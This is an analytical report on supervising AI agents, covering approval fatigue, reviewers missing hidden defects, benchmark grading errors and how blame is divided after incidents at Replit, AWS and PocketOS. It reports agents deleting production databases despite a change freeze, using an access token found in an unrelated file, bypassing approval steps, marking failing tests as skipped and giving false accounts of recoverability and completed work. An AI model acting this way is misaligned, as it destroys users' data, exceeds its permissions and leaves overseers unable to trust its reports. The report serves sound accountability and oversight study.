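The manager who wrote "last quarter" also approved the closings and the letters, after nine seconds and based on a summary with no dates. That approval needs to be judged separately, as does the work of anyone who reviews an agent's output or writes the test that scores it. People who write briefs usually go wrong by leaving something out, while approvers and reviewers mostly fail to notice something, often after a long series of error-free results.

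### Why supervisors stop checking

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of looking for independent evidence. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) connects it with a problem the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). When a machine takes over routine work, the people who did it become supervisors. They still have to step in when the machine fails, but they no longer get the practice that would prepare them for it, and they become less ready as the machine gets better. According to Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, who analysed 695 incidents, agents have spread this problem from control-room operators to ordinary users.

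A more accurate agent can be safer overall even if its supervisor catches a smaller share of its errors. If an agent errs on a share e of its actions and its supervisor catches a share c of the errors, the share of actions that go wrong unnoticed is e(1 − c). Suppose a new model cuts e from 5% to 1%, but the supervisor, who now rarely sees an error, catches 10% of errors instead of 50%. Unnoticed errors fall from 2.5% to 0.9% of actions. But if the firm still assumes that its supervisor catches half of the errors, it will trust approvals far too much.

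### How people answer permission requests

Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people click through so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve.

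The 97% doesn't prove that people aren't reading. Let d be the share of requests that are dangerous, h the share of dangerous requests that a user refuses, and f the share of safe requests that the user refuses. The refusal rate is then

d × h + (1 − d) × f

If 3% of requests are dangerous, a perfect reviewer, who refuses every dangerous request and no safe ones (h = 1, f = 0), refuses 3% of all requests. A reviewer who refuses 3% of requests at random (h = f = 0.03) has the same refusal rate. To tell the two apart, somebody has to plant a dangerous request and check whether each reviewer refuses it.

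Anthropic ran a study with 1,053 paid testers, who knew it was about coding but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the early and late rates come from different people, and those who had already clicked through 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start.

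Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. It missed 116, and the testers refused only 6 of those. Using both would therefore have stopped about half a percentage point more of the commands than the reviewer alone.

The company published these results to justify making the automated reviewer the default. The testers also worked in a test environment, and people may read more carefully when their own files are at risk. Anthropic also examined real sessions, but only ones its safety system had flagged. A model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. Users choose their mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The catch rate for working developers is uncertain, but a firm shouldn't treat routine approvals as a reliable safeguard.

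Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. Rejecting a plan wastes little work because the agent hasn't carried it out yet, and some of these users probably just preferred another approach. Even so, people seem more willing to disagree with a plan than with a command, so the plan is a better place to ask for their judgement.

Often, nobody reviews the individual action. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes similar options for the company's coding agent. A user can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session, and an automatic reviewer can approve some requests without asking anyone. An investigator should therefore establish whether a person saw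 the request. If the user had already approved every action of that type, the investigator should examine that earlier decision.

### Checks that miss the fault

A reviewer can do a lot of checking and still miss the fault. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 programmers complete short Python tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent supplied code with a defect that the required checks didn't catch. The researchers had told the programmers that these checks covered only basic functions, but the programmers fixed the defect in just 28 of those 71 tasks.

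| How far the programmer got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in general terms, for example by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In one task, code meant to total a member's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily reveal this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should then be zero.

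In 29 of the 43 misses, the programmer never tested anything specific to the task. Most of these programmers had done some extra checking, so a reader can't conclude from a log of test runs that the reviewer tested the right thing. Confidence was also a poor guide, since in 34 of the 43 misses the programmer rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time was more informative, as programmers who recognised the defect averaged 10.8 minutes on the task and those who missed it averaged 5.8, although some of the extra time probably went into the repair.

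Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, but there were only seven people in one group and six in the other. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A firm may therefore gain little by appointing its most enthusiastic agent user as reviewer. Someone who can do the work unaided is probably a better choice.

Seeing an agent fail made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Feedback may have a more lasting effect. After the programmers saw their results for the first three tasks, the share of defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They checked about as often as before, but their checks were better targeted. Practice may explain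 some of the improvement.

In another experiment, people sometimes adopted the agent's mistakes. *CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gave 45 students and recent graduates programming tasks with vague requirements and misleading old code, designed so that an agent working alone would fail. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, solved fewer than 1% of such tasks by itself. People solved 19% alone and 31% with an agent.

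The person mainly contributed independent judgement about what the task required, and the pairs failed when it was missing. Some participants accepted the agent's wrong approach, for example when participant and agent both copied a slow method from the old code without questioning it. Others had sound ideas but let the agent pursue the wrong approach for more than 40 of the 60 minutes before reviewing its work. Luo and colleagues describe these patterns but do not count them.

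The agent made the first mistake in both cases, but the human errors need different remedies. Seeing the plan earlier would have helped the people who reviewed too late. It would have done little to help those who shared the agent's misreading, unless they had worked out their own approach before reading the agent's. Working with the agent also raised participants' confidence by an average of 1.6 points on a five-point scale, although more than two-thirds of their attempts with it failed.

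### Failures that are hard to see

Some failures are hard to notice, however careful the reviewer is. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, a study from Microsoft and Georgia Tech, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents. They used a language model to find 4,367 posts that described a failure and to sort the failures into 23 categories. They then asked 73 experienced users to read five short scenarios each and rate how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice.

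The categories that users rated more severe tended to be the ones they rated harder to notice (rank correlation −0.61). Failures that were both severe and hard to notice included bypassing security controls, taking consequential actions without asking, giving other agents too much power, and reporting work that the agent hadn't done.

These ratings are opinions about written scenarios. Nobody measured how often people detect such failures, and a reader may rate a failure as more severe because it sounds hard to spot. People who said they had experienced a failure rated it as less severe and easier to notice than people who only thought it plausible did. This is partly a selection effect, since users can't report a failure they never noticed.

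Two of the categories affect how an investigator should judge an approval. In 10.3% of the failures reported on Reddit, the agent misreported what it had done, for example by claiming to have updated 15 files when it had missed one. In 11.5%, it departed from the expected work, sometimes from a plan that the user had approved. Someone who approves a sound plan isn't approving a departure from it. Both figures are shares of complaints, mostly about coding, and don't show how often agents behave this way.

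Among the 695 incidents that the Carnegie Mellon researchers studied, 152 (22%) involved an error that nobody noticed before it affected later actions or other people. In another 60, the failure was visible but nobody had a real chance to stop it in time. The agent was working with high autonomy in 54 of those. One agent deleted a database and its backups in about nine seconds, too fast for anyone to step in. Another exported 45,000 customer records without needing anyone's approval, and the system logged the export only after the data had left. The incidents come from public reports, so they don't show how common either problem is. But when a run gave nobody anything to approve, an investigator could still mistakenly look for a careless approver.

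Adding an approval step doesn't always solve this. Wang and colleagues list four ways such a step can fail:

- the agent skips it;
- it doesn't cover the one operation that matters;
- the agent inherits the authority of the person whose approval it was supposed to need;
- people get into the habit of approving everything.

Only the last of these involves an error by the approver, and even then the people who designed the system may share the responsibility.

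Approvers also depend on reports that they can't check. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes one operator who supervised coding agents on one platform. Testing changes on a copy worked well for behaviour the operator could see. The clearest failures involved backups, audits, monitoring and automatic recovery, which the operator could judge only from software-generated evidence. Additional reviewers and monitors were useful, but the operator couldn't treat their output as fact. For example, a file restored from a backup would be much better evidence that the backup exists than a "backup complete" message.

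### A test for an approver's error

After confirming that a person approved the particular action, an investigator can ask three questions to tell a careless approval from one the approver had little chance of getting right.

1. What did the approver see? The fact that would have exposed the problem should have been on the screen, or one obvious click away, and it should have been true.
2. What could the approver have checked in the time available? A developer who receives 200 requests a day and spends a minute on each needs three hours and twenty minutes. If the firm doesn't allow that time, it has chosen to have some requests approved unread. The approver also needs enough knowledge to understand the request.
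3. Was refusal a real option? It wasn't if the action had already happened, if the approver had no authority to stop it, or if the firm punished people for delays. The record of earlier refusals, and what happened after them, is good evidence here.

An approval is careless if the problem was visible, the approver had time to find it, and the approver could have refused. Otherwise, most of the fault lies with whoever designed the screen, set the workload or removed the option to refuse. Small changes to the invoice case change who is most at fault.

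| What happened at the approval | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The summary gave no dates, and there was nothing else to open (the original case) | The screen hid the problem |
| The summary said "1 January to 31 March" | Careless approval, because the manager knew the firm's quarters and could have read the dates in seconds |
| The dates were on page 14 of an attachment, and the manager had 40 approvals to finish in an hour | The screen and the workload were at fault |
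| The summary said "February to April", but the action covered January to March | The agent or the harness misreported the action |
| The letters had already gone out when the request appeared | No approver's error, because refusal could not have stopped them |

In the original case, the manager's failure to ask which dates the summary covered was an error only if the firm had made checking the dates part of the manager's job. An auditor could object that the manager should have asked anyway, because the question would have taken a minute and a letter can't be taken back once it is sent. But the manager believed that "last quarter" was clear and saw no sign that the agent had misread it. If the firm had made the check part of the job, approving any summary without dates would have been careless.

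Hindsight makes this judgement harder, because an investigator who already knows the dates were wrong will notice that the summary omits them. The test suggested earlier, in which managers who don't know about the mistake review the summary, can be made fairer. Half of them would see the original and half a version with the dates, mixed in with ordinary requests. If nearly everyone approves the original but refuses the version with the dates, the screen was at fault. The manager who approved the request was careless if most people shown the original stop and ask about the dates.

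Nearly everyone might also approve the version with the dates, just as 86% of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command. Each approval would still be a human judgement error, because the approver should have read what was on the screen. But replacing the manager would not help if most replacements would do the same. The firm would do better to send fewer approval requests, or to have software compare the dates with its calendar.

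### When the yardstick is wrong

All of this assumes that the run really failed. That judgment depends on an expected answer, a test or, in many benchmarks, a conversation with a language model playing the customer. People choose or build all three, and any of them can cause a good run to be marked as failed or a bad one as passed.

| Source of the error | A correct agent looks wrong | A wrong agent looks right |
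|---|---|---|
| Expected answer | The answer key contains a mistake | The agent makes the same mistake as the key |
| Test | The test looks for a file in a place that the task never named | The test passes code that ignores refunds |
| Simulated user | The user gives up early or abandons its goal | The user volunteers a fact that the agent should have asked for |

Mistakes in the answer key matter more as agents improve. Let a be the share of tasks that an agent really gets right and e the chance that the grader rejects a correct answer. If the grader never accepts a wrong answer, the share of apparent failures that are actually correct is

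ae / (ae + 1 − a)

Suppose the grader's error rate, e, is 2%. If an agent gets half of its tasks right, about 2% of its apparent failures are the grader's mistakes. That share rises to 15% for an agent that gets 90% right, and to about half for one that gets 98% right. When a strong agent appears to fail, an investigator should therefore work through the expected answer again before searching the run for a bad step.

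Rechecking only the failures introduces a bias, because it can raise an agent's score but never lower it. If an agent makes the same mistake as the answer key, its run counts as a success and nobody rechecks it. Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Knowledge*, checked for both wrongly marked failures and wrongly marked successes when they built a set of 97 customer-service tasks for an imaginary bank. Two reviewers who hadn't written the tasks confirmed each expected result and worked through at least one valid solution by hand. After the agents had attempted the tasks, the team reviewed all the runs for loopholes that let an agent succeed without the intended reasoning.

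Loopholes in tests also cause trouble in everyday work. A developer quoted by Mittal and colleagues asked an agent to make some failing tests pass, and the agent marked them to be skipped. The agent was at fault because it defeated the purpose of the request. A reviewer who then counts "no failing tests" as success makes a second error, which they could avoid by checking how many tests ran.

Simulated users are harder to check because they behave differently in every run. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested one agent, GPT-5.5, on 375 service tasks with seven different models playing the customer. The agent's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%, depending on which model played the customer. Each model played each task only once, so chance accounts for some of the spread.

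In 24.4% of the agent's successful runs, the simulated customer had broken its own instructions. Most often, it gave information before the agent asked, such as a name and telephone number in its first message. This had little effect on the success rate, but it meant that the agent could pass without showing that it would have asked for the information. In successful runs where this happened, the agent made about one fewer tool call on average. More rarely, the customer abandoned its goal, for example by stopping early or accepting a result that its instructions ruled out. The agent's success rate was about 52 percentage points lower in those runs, and an investigator who saw only the result would probably blame the agent.

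Shi and colleagues found fewer serious problems. Two people read 194 of their conversations and found only 4 in which the simulated customer made an error that could have stopped a competent agent from succeeding. The two results are compatible because most of the violations that Jain and Sandhu counted made little difference to the outcome, and because Shi and colleagues simulated the customer with a single model that they had already found to make few critical errors.

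The check on the simulated customer can fail too. Jain and Sandhu used a language model to judge whether each customer had followed its instructions. In 54 telephone-support runs, the customer never performed an action the task required of it, such as changing a setting on its phone, but the judge still passed the customer on every criterion in 23 of those runs. Comparing the customer's claims with the recorded state of the phone is more reliable than having another model judge the conversation. If a customer says it has turned off airplane mode but the record shows the setting never changed, the agent's next step may have been reasonable even though the task failed.

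## How people and companies assign blame after an incident

The firm in the invoice case now has to act on its verdict on each decision. Its customers need corrected letters, the accountant may want the manager disciplined, and the firm could ask the company that sold it the agent for compensation. People use the word "responsible" in all of these discussions, so they can easily mistake a finding about causes for a conclusion about who deserves blame or who should pay.

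### Cause, blame and liability

A cause is something that changed the outcome, while blame depends on what a person knew or should have checked. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or put it right, and someone can be liable without having done anything wrong.

In the invoice case, the vague brief helped cause the wrong letters, but the manager wasn't necessarily to blame. Either way, the firm owes a correction to the customer with the disputed January invoice.

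Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe several legal rules that separate blame from payment. Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs an employee commits at work. Strict product liability can make a manufacturer pay even if nobody proves it was careless, and the European Union will apply it to AI products released from 9 December 2026. Joint and several liability lets a victim collect the full compensation from any defendant who is partly at fault. Suppose a victim loses $100,000 and is 1% at fault, a wealthy company is 1% at fault, and a company with little money is 98% at fault. The victim can collect $99,000 from the wealthy company.

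An AI system can be a cause of an incident, but American law doesn't treat it as a legal person, so nobody can sue it. Engineers can use a finding that the model reasoned badly to decide what to repair, but the finding doesn't settle whether the developer, the company that deployed the model or the user should pay.

### Replit's deletion of a production database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an agent from the software company Replit. He had told the agent to freeze all changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent then deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had run commands without permission after some database queries came back empty. It also told him that Replit's rollback feature couldn't restore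 the data, but the rollback worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025).

Lemkin first blamed the agent and Replit. In a later account, SaaStr said the biggest problem was that the agent had direct access to live data during development. The company asked whether this was its own fault, and admitted it had never imagined that the development and live versions shared one database.

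Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and didn't blame Lemkin. TechTarget reported that he said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". That might explain the agent's false claim about recovery, since The Stack quoted Replit documentation that described rollbacks as including database changes.

The public accounts don't include the agent's full input, so readers can't tell whether the order to freeze changes was still in it when the agent deleted the database, or whether anything in it identified the data as live. Lemkin concluded that nobody could enforce a freeze in tools like Replit, which suggests that his freeze was only an instruction to the model. If the harness had dropped that instruction, part of the fault would lie with the harness. It is also unclear what Lemkin's eleven warnings in capital letters were about. SaaStr connects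 them with unauthorised code changes, while The Register quotes him on them just after describing a database of 4,000 invented people.

### The AWS outage and Amazon's Kiro agent

In mid-December 2025, engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, let the Kiro coding agent make changes to a system that shows customers their cloud costs. *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*, a February 2026 Financial Times article, reported that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours, according to the newspaper's four sources. Employees said the company's AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them, and the engineers hadn't needed the usual approval from a second person.

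Amazon replied publicly that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said the incident affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. Amazon had also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

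Amazon's explanation could be true but incomplete. Broad permissions explain why Kiro was able to delete the environment, but not why it did. An engineer with the same permissions could have deleted it too, but it would be more useful to know how many engineers would have done so given the same task. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but its statement included no figures.

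The public record doesn't show what the engineer asked Kiro to do, who set the permissions, or whether Kiro asked for approval before the deletion. Accounts also differ on who was responsible for the missing second approval. The newspaper wrote that the engineers didn't require it, whereas Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon write that Kiro "bypassed" it. The newspaper also reported a second AI-related outage at AWS, a claim Amazon called "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

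Amazon has a reason to defend Kiro because it sells the tool. Some employees who spoke to the newspaper were sceptical of AI tools. The company was tracking whether 80% of its developers used AI for coding every week.

*2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026) reports that on 11 March Amazon published another correction, this time about outages on its shopping site. Amazon said that in one incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It still called this a user error with a cause "unrelated to AI", and added that its systems had let the error spread further than it should have. By Amazon's account, the wiki, the tool's advice, the engineer's decision and the systems' weak limits all contributed, but the term "user error" covers only the engineering team's part.

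Fortune (2026) cites reports that an internal Amazon document had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting. No public evidence establishes whether the deletion corrected a mistake or protected the company's reputation.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies, lost its live database in nine seconds. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. A coding agent from Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it encountered a mismatch between credentials. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. The agent did so with an access token it found in an unrelated file. The volume held both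 the live data and its backups.

Crane blames Cursor and Railway. He had created the token to manage web domains, and he says that nothing warned him it could also delete data. He adds that Railway's tokens can't be limited to one environment or type of operation.

Railway disagrees about the tokens. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes for the company that narrower tokens existed, including some for a single project or environment, but that this one gave access to the whole account. He concedes that the token creation process "didn't make it obvious which one to pick", and that deletions through Railway's API took effect immediately, while those made in its dashboard could be undone for 48 hours. Crane quotes Railway's chief executive as first replying that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible", but Abdelwahab says the API had always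 worked this way.

A narrower token might not have saved the data. Abdelwahab lists no tokens limited to one type of operation, apart from permissions for third-party apps. If Crane needed to manage the live site's domains, even a token limited to that site's project might have allowed its database to be deleted. In that case, choosing the wrong token would be a less important cause than Railway's post suggests.

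Press accounts also differ. The Freedom of the Press Foundation partly blames the loss on a decision to give the agent access to the live system, but Crane describes no such decision. In his account, the agent found the token itself. The Verge, in *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"*, says the agent deleted the data through Railway's interface for AI agents, while Abdelwahab says it used an older interface. Crane's first post, written more than 30 hours after the deletion, said the latest backup he could recover was three months old. Railway's chief executive later confirmed to ABC News that the company had restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

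Crane doesn't say whether Cursor was set to ask before running commands. If someone had turned that setting off, or had approved the command, PocketOS would share more of the blame.

### What the companies repaired

The companies' later changes are useful evidence about which causes they could control.

| Incident | Public explanation | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | Lemkin blamed the agent and Replit; Masad said the deletion should never have been possible | Separate databases for development and live apps; plans for a mode in which the agent can only plan; a promised refund and postmortem |
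| AWS | Amazon blamed access settings; a senior employee said engineers had let the agent work without intervention | Mandatory peer review for access to live systems; staff training |
| PocketOS | Crane blamed Cursor and Railway; Railway pointed to the token and the agent's choice but admitted design problems | Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour undo period to its programming interface |

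NDTV reported that Masad promised a refund, and Replit's documentation now describes the separate databases. Most of the technical changes limit what an agent can do or make its actions easier to undo. Amazon made changes of this kind too, although it had blamed a user.

Tom's Hardware read Railway's explanation as an admission of some fault. But a repair doesn't prove that a company was careless before, because the company may have learned of the danger only from the incident. American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use later repairs to prove negligence, partly because allowing it would discourage companies from making repairs.

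### What the agents' confessions are worth

The agents in the Replit and PocketOS cases both wrote confessions, which news reports quoted widely. An agent's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but some of what these agents wrote can be checked against other evidence.

Replit's agent called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part". It had deleted the database, as it said, but it was wrong that the data could not be recovered. Lemkin told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's account. The agent also wrote that it had panicked, which no log could confirm. When Lemkin asked it to rate the severity of its actions on a 100-point scale, it gave a score that was not based on any measurement.

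After deleting a volume at a hosting company, the PocketOS agent wrote that it had "violated every principle" it had been given. The safety rule it quoted prohibits destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code. The agent extended the rule to databases by arguing that deleting one is worse. That is a sensible reading of the rule's purpose, but it doesn't show that the agent had considered the rule before it acted. Crane presents the confession as the agent "on the record" and notes that the rules match those in Cursor's and PocketOS's instructions, which anyone could confirm by reading the instructions.

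Both confessions also leave out other people's decisions. Replit's agent blamed only itself, although the shared database was also a cause. The PocketOS agent didn't mention the token's excessive permissions. Crane had asked the agent why it did it, a question that invites an answer about the agent alone. People tend to believe a human confession partly because confessing has consequences for the person, but an agent loses nothing by accepting blame.

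An investigator could test one claim in the PocketOS confession by rerunning the task. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. In the reruns, the investigator could tell the agent that the volume holds live data and see whether it still deletes the volume.

### Experiments on blame

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked 1,801 people to consider mistakes by a two-member team at a bank, such as discriminating against loan applicants. In half of the cases, one member was an AI. The descriptions didn't reveal which member had caused the mistake. Participants rated the human's responsibility on a 100-point scale.

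| Study | People | Human working with an AI | Human working with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: judging oneself | 302 | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 2: judging someone else, serious harm | 602 in study 2 | 65.6 | 51.4 |
| 2: judging someone else, minor harm | | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| 3: judging oneself | 296 | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| 4: judging someone else | 601 in study 4 | 64.1 | 55.1 |
| 4: judging oneself | | 55.6 | 45.3 |

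People assigned the human 7 to 14 more points of responsibility when the teammate was an AI. In the fourth study, they judged themselves 8 to 10 points more leniently than others, but the AI's presence raised both ratings by similar amounts. The researchers attribute the effect to people seeing the AI as having less freedom to act. The team didn't preregister the studies (publish its analysis plan beforehand), but the effect appeared in all four.

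Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told participants exactly who had done what. In their basic story, a user asks an AI to make money, and the AI hacks bank accounts to do it. Fifty people rated the AI as more of a cause than the user (80 to 42 on a 100-point scale) and more blameworthy (78 to 45). A second experiment with about 160 people varied who made the decisions.

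| Who chose what | Cause: user | Cause: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the hacking | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| The user chose the goal, the AI chose the hacking | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

People mostly blamed whoever chose to hack, but they blamed humans more than AIs for that choice. In another experiment, the AI asked for money and a human decided to hack the accounts. People gave that human a blame rating of 94, compared with 74 for an AI that made the same choice.

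The researchers' description of the software also affected ratings of the user. When they presented the AI as two components, a language model that planned and a tool that acted, the user's blame fell from 50 to 28, although the user's actions were the same. Adding a developer who had skipped security tests also lowered the user's ratings but hardly changed the AI's. An incident report that describes five software components and one person could therefore make that person seem less to blame than a report that calls the same software "the AI".

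Nguyen and colleagues studied how people divide fault when an AI can't be held liable. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four cases, including one in which an AI deleted business data. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself. Of the 190 jurors in this analysis, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one case. The researchers then told all the jurors that an AI can't legally bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

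Three jurors in a case about a leaked manuscript began with the same division.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second answer of one juror | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second answer of another | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second answer of the last | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first of these jurors gave all of the AI's fault to the deployer. The next kept the other parties' relative shares the same. If a party first had s% of the fault and the AI had a%, this gives the party

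100s / (100 − a)

For the victim, that is 1,000/85, or about 12%. The last juror raised both the victim's and the user's shares by more than this formula would.

In 71 of the 97 answers that had given the AI some fault (73%), jurors moved part of it to the victim or the user instead of giving it all to the deployer. Under the stricter standard, which adjusts for proportional changes, they did so in 26 of 95 (27%). The lower figure is better evidence of a real shift, because spreading an absent party's share proportionally is normal legal practice. Even that figure may be too high, since some jurors may have just changed their minds, and no comparison group answered twice without hearing about the law.

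### Why the results differ

Nyilasy and colleagues compared how much people blame a human working with an AI and a human working with another person. Carro and Lagnado compared how much people blame the human and the AI in the same story. Someone could therefore blame an AI more than its user and still blame that user more than if the user had worked with another person.

The studies also gave people different information. Participants blamed the human when nobody knew who had made the mistake, but mostly blamed the AI when they knew it had chosen the harmful action. Perceived autonomy can explain both results, because an AI that chooses its own methods seems more autonomous than one that assists with loan applications. In the jury experiment, the answers had to add up to 100%, so removing the AI meant that someone else's share had to rise.

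A company's choice of words could therefore affect where the public puts the blame. Amazon described the AWS outage as "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue", while the newspaper's sources said that Kiro had "determined" the best course of action. Readers of the first description will probably blame the engineer more than readers of the second. However, the participants in all of these experiments read short, invented stories, and an investigator with a full log may be less easily swayed.

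### Hindsight and the nearest human

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable after it has happened. A senior AWS employee called the AI-related outages "entirely foreseeable", but only after they had happened. A written warning from before the outages would be much better evidence that someone should have foreseen them.

Suppose 2,000 companies keep a powerful access token in an ordinary file, and in one year an agent misuses the token at one of them. Anyone investigating that company sees a decision that ended in disaster, but before the incident it carried a risk of 1 in 2,000. The decision could still have been careless. If the loss would be $1 million, the expected loss is $500, which easily justifies a few minutes checking the token. But this reasoning applies only if the owner knew, or had reason to suspect, that the token could delete data.

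Blame often falls on the person closest to the failure. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system and its makers.

The engineer who followed the outdated wiki fits this description fairly well, because Amazon's label covers neither the tool nor the systems that let the error spread. Whether the engineer in the Kiro case fits depends on who set the permissions. Much of the blame is fair if the engineer knowingly gave Kiro excessive access, but the description fits better if another team assigned that access without the engineer's knowledge.

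The experiments suggest that moral crumple zones are most likely when the cause is unclear. In the story where the AI plainly chose the crime, participants blamed the AI more than the user. Good logs may therefore protect employees from unfair blame as well as expose their mistakes.

People and companies can also shift blame onto the agent. Saying that it "went rogue" is convenient for everyone else involved, because the agent can't defend itself, be fired or pay compensation.

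### Do people who grant wide access deserve the blame?

Some people reply that talk of crumple zones excuses those who chose to give agents so much power. An agent can't delete a database it can't reach, and limiting access usually takes less work than making a model reliable. The person who grants access also benefits from the faster work. On this view, Amazon was right to emphasise permissions, and PocketOS should have checked what its token could do before storing it where an agent could read it.

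This argument is a strong reason for prevention, and it often supports making the people who deploy agents pay for the damage, but it is a weaker reason to blame them alone. A manager who gives an employee a master key is responsible for that decision, but an employee who uses it to empty the safe is also at fault. The person who deploys an agent also isn't always the only one who determines its access. Lemkin used the database setup that Replit had designed, and Railway admits that the easiest way to create a token gave it more permissions than the job required.

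How much blame a person deserves depends on what they could have known. Lemkin had little reason in July 2025 to suspect that the development and live versions shared a database. By April 2026, such incidents had received wide coverage, and Crane's post lists several involving Cursor. He may have learned of them only after the incident, but by then a software company that stored powerful credentials had good reason to check them. PocketOS therefore probably deserves some blame, even if Crane is right about Cursor and Railway.

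### Limiting misplaced blame

The best protection against hindsight bias is to judge each step on what was known at the time. The test suggested for the invoice approval, in which reviewers don't know the outcome, would also work for the PocketOS token. Reviewers would see the screen where Crane created the token, but wouldn't be told that an agent later used it.

Investigators should write down the causes before anyone discusses discipline or compensation. People have less reason to hide a mistake when admitting it doesn't immediately get them fired. The firm can also agree with its vendors in advance on who will restore data and pay for losses, so customers don't have to wait until the argument about blame ends.

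Investigators should list every person, company and piece of software involved before assigning fault, and describe each in similar detail. They should also keep earlier drafts of their report and record why they removed any suspected cause. If Amazon had published its reasons for deleting the reference to AI-assisted changes, readers could have judged whether the deletion was a correction.

A report that labels an incident "user error" or "AI error" should also state which decision was wrong, what information was available at the time, and what better option the person or agent had. For example, "The manager approved the wrong invoices" is true, but it makes the manager sound careless if the report omits that the summary gave no dates.
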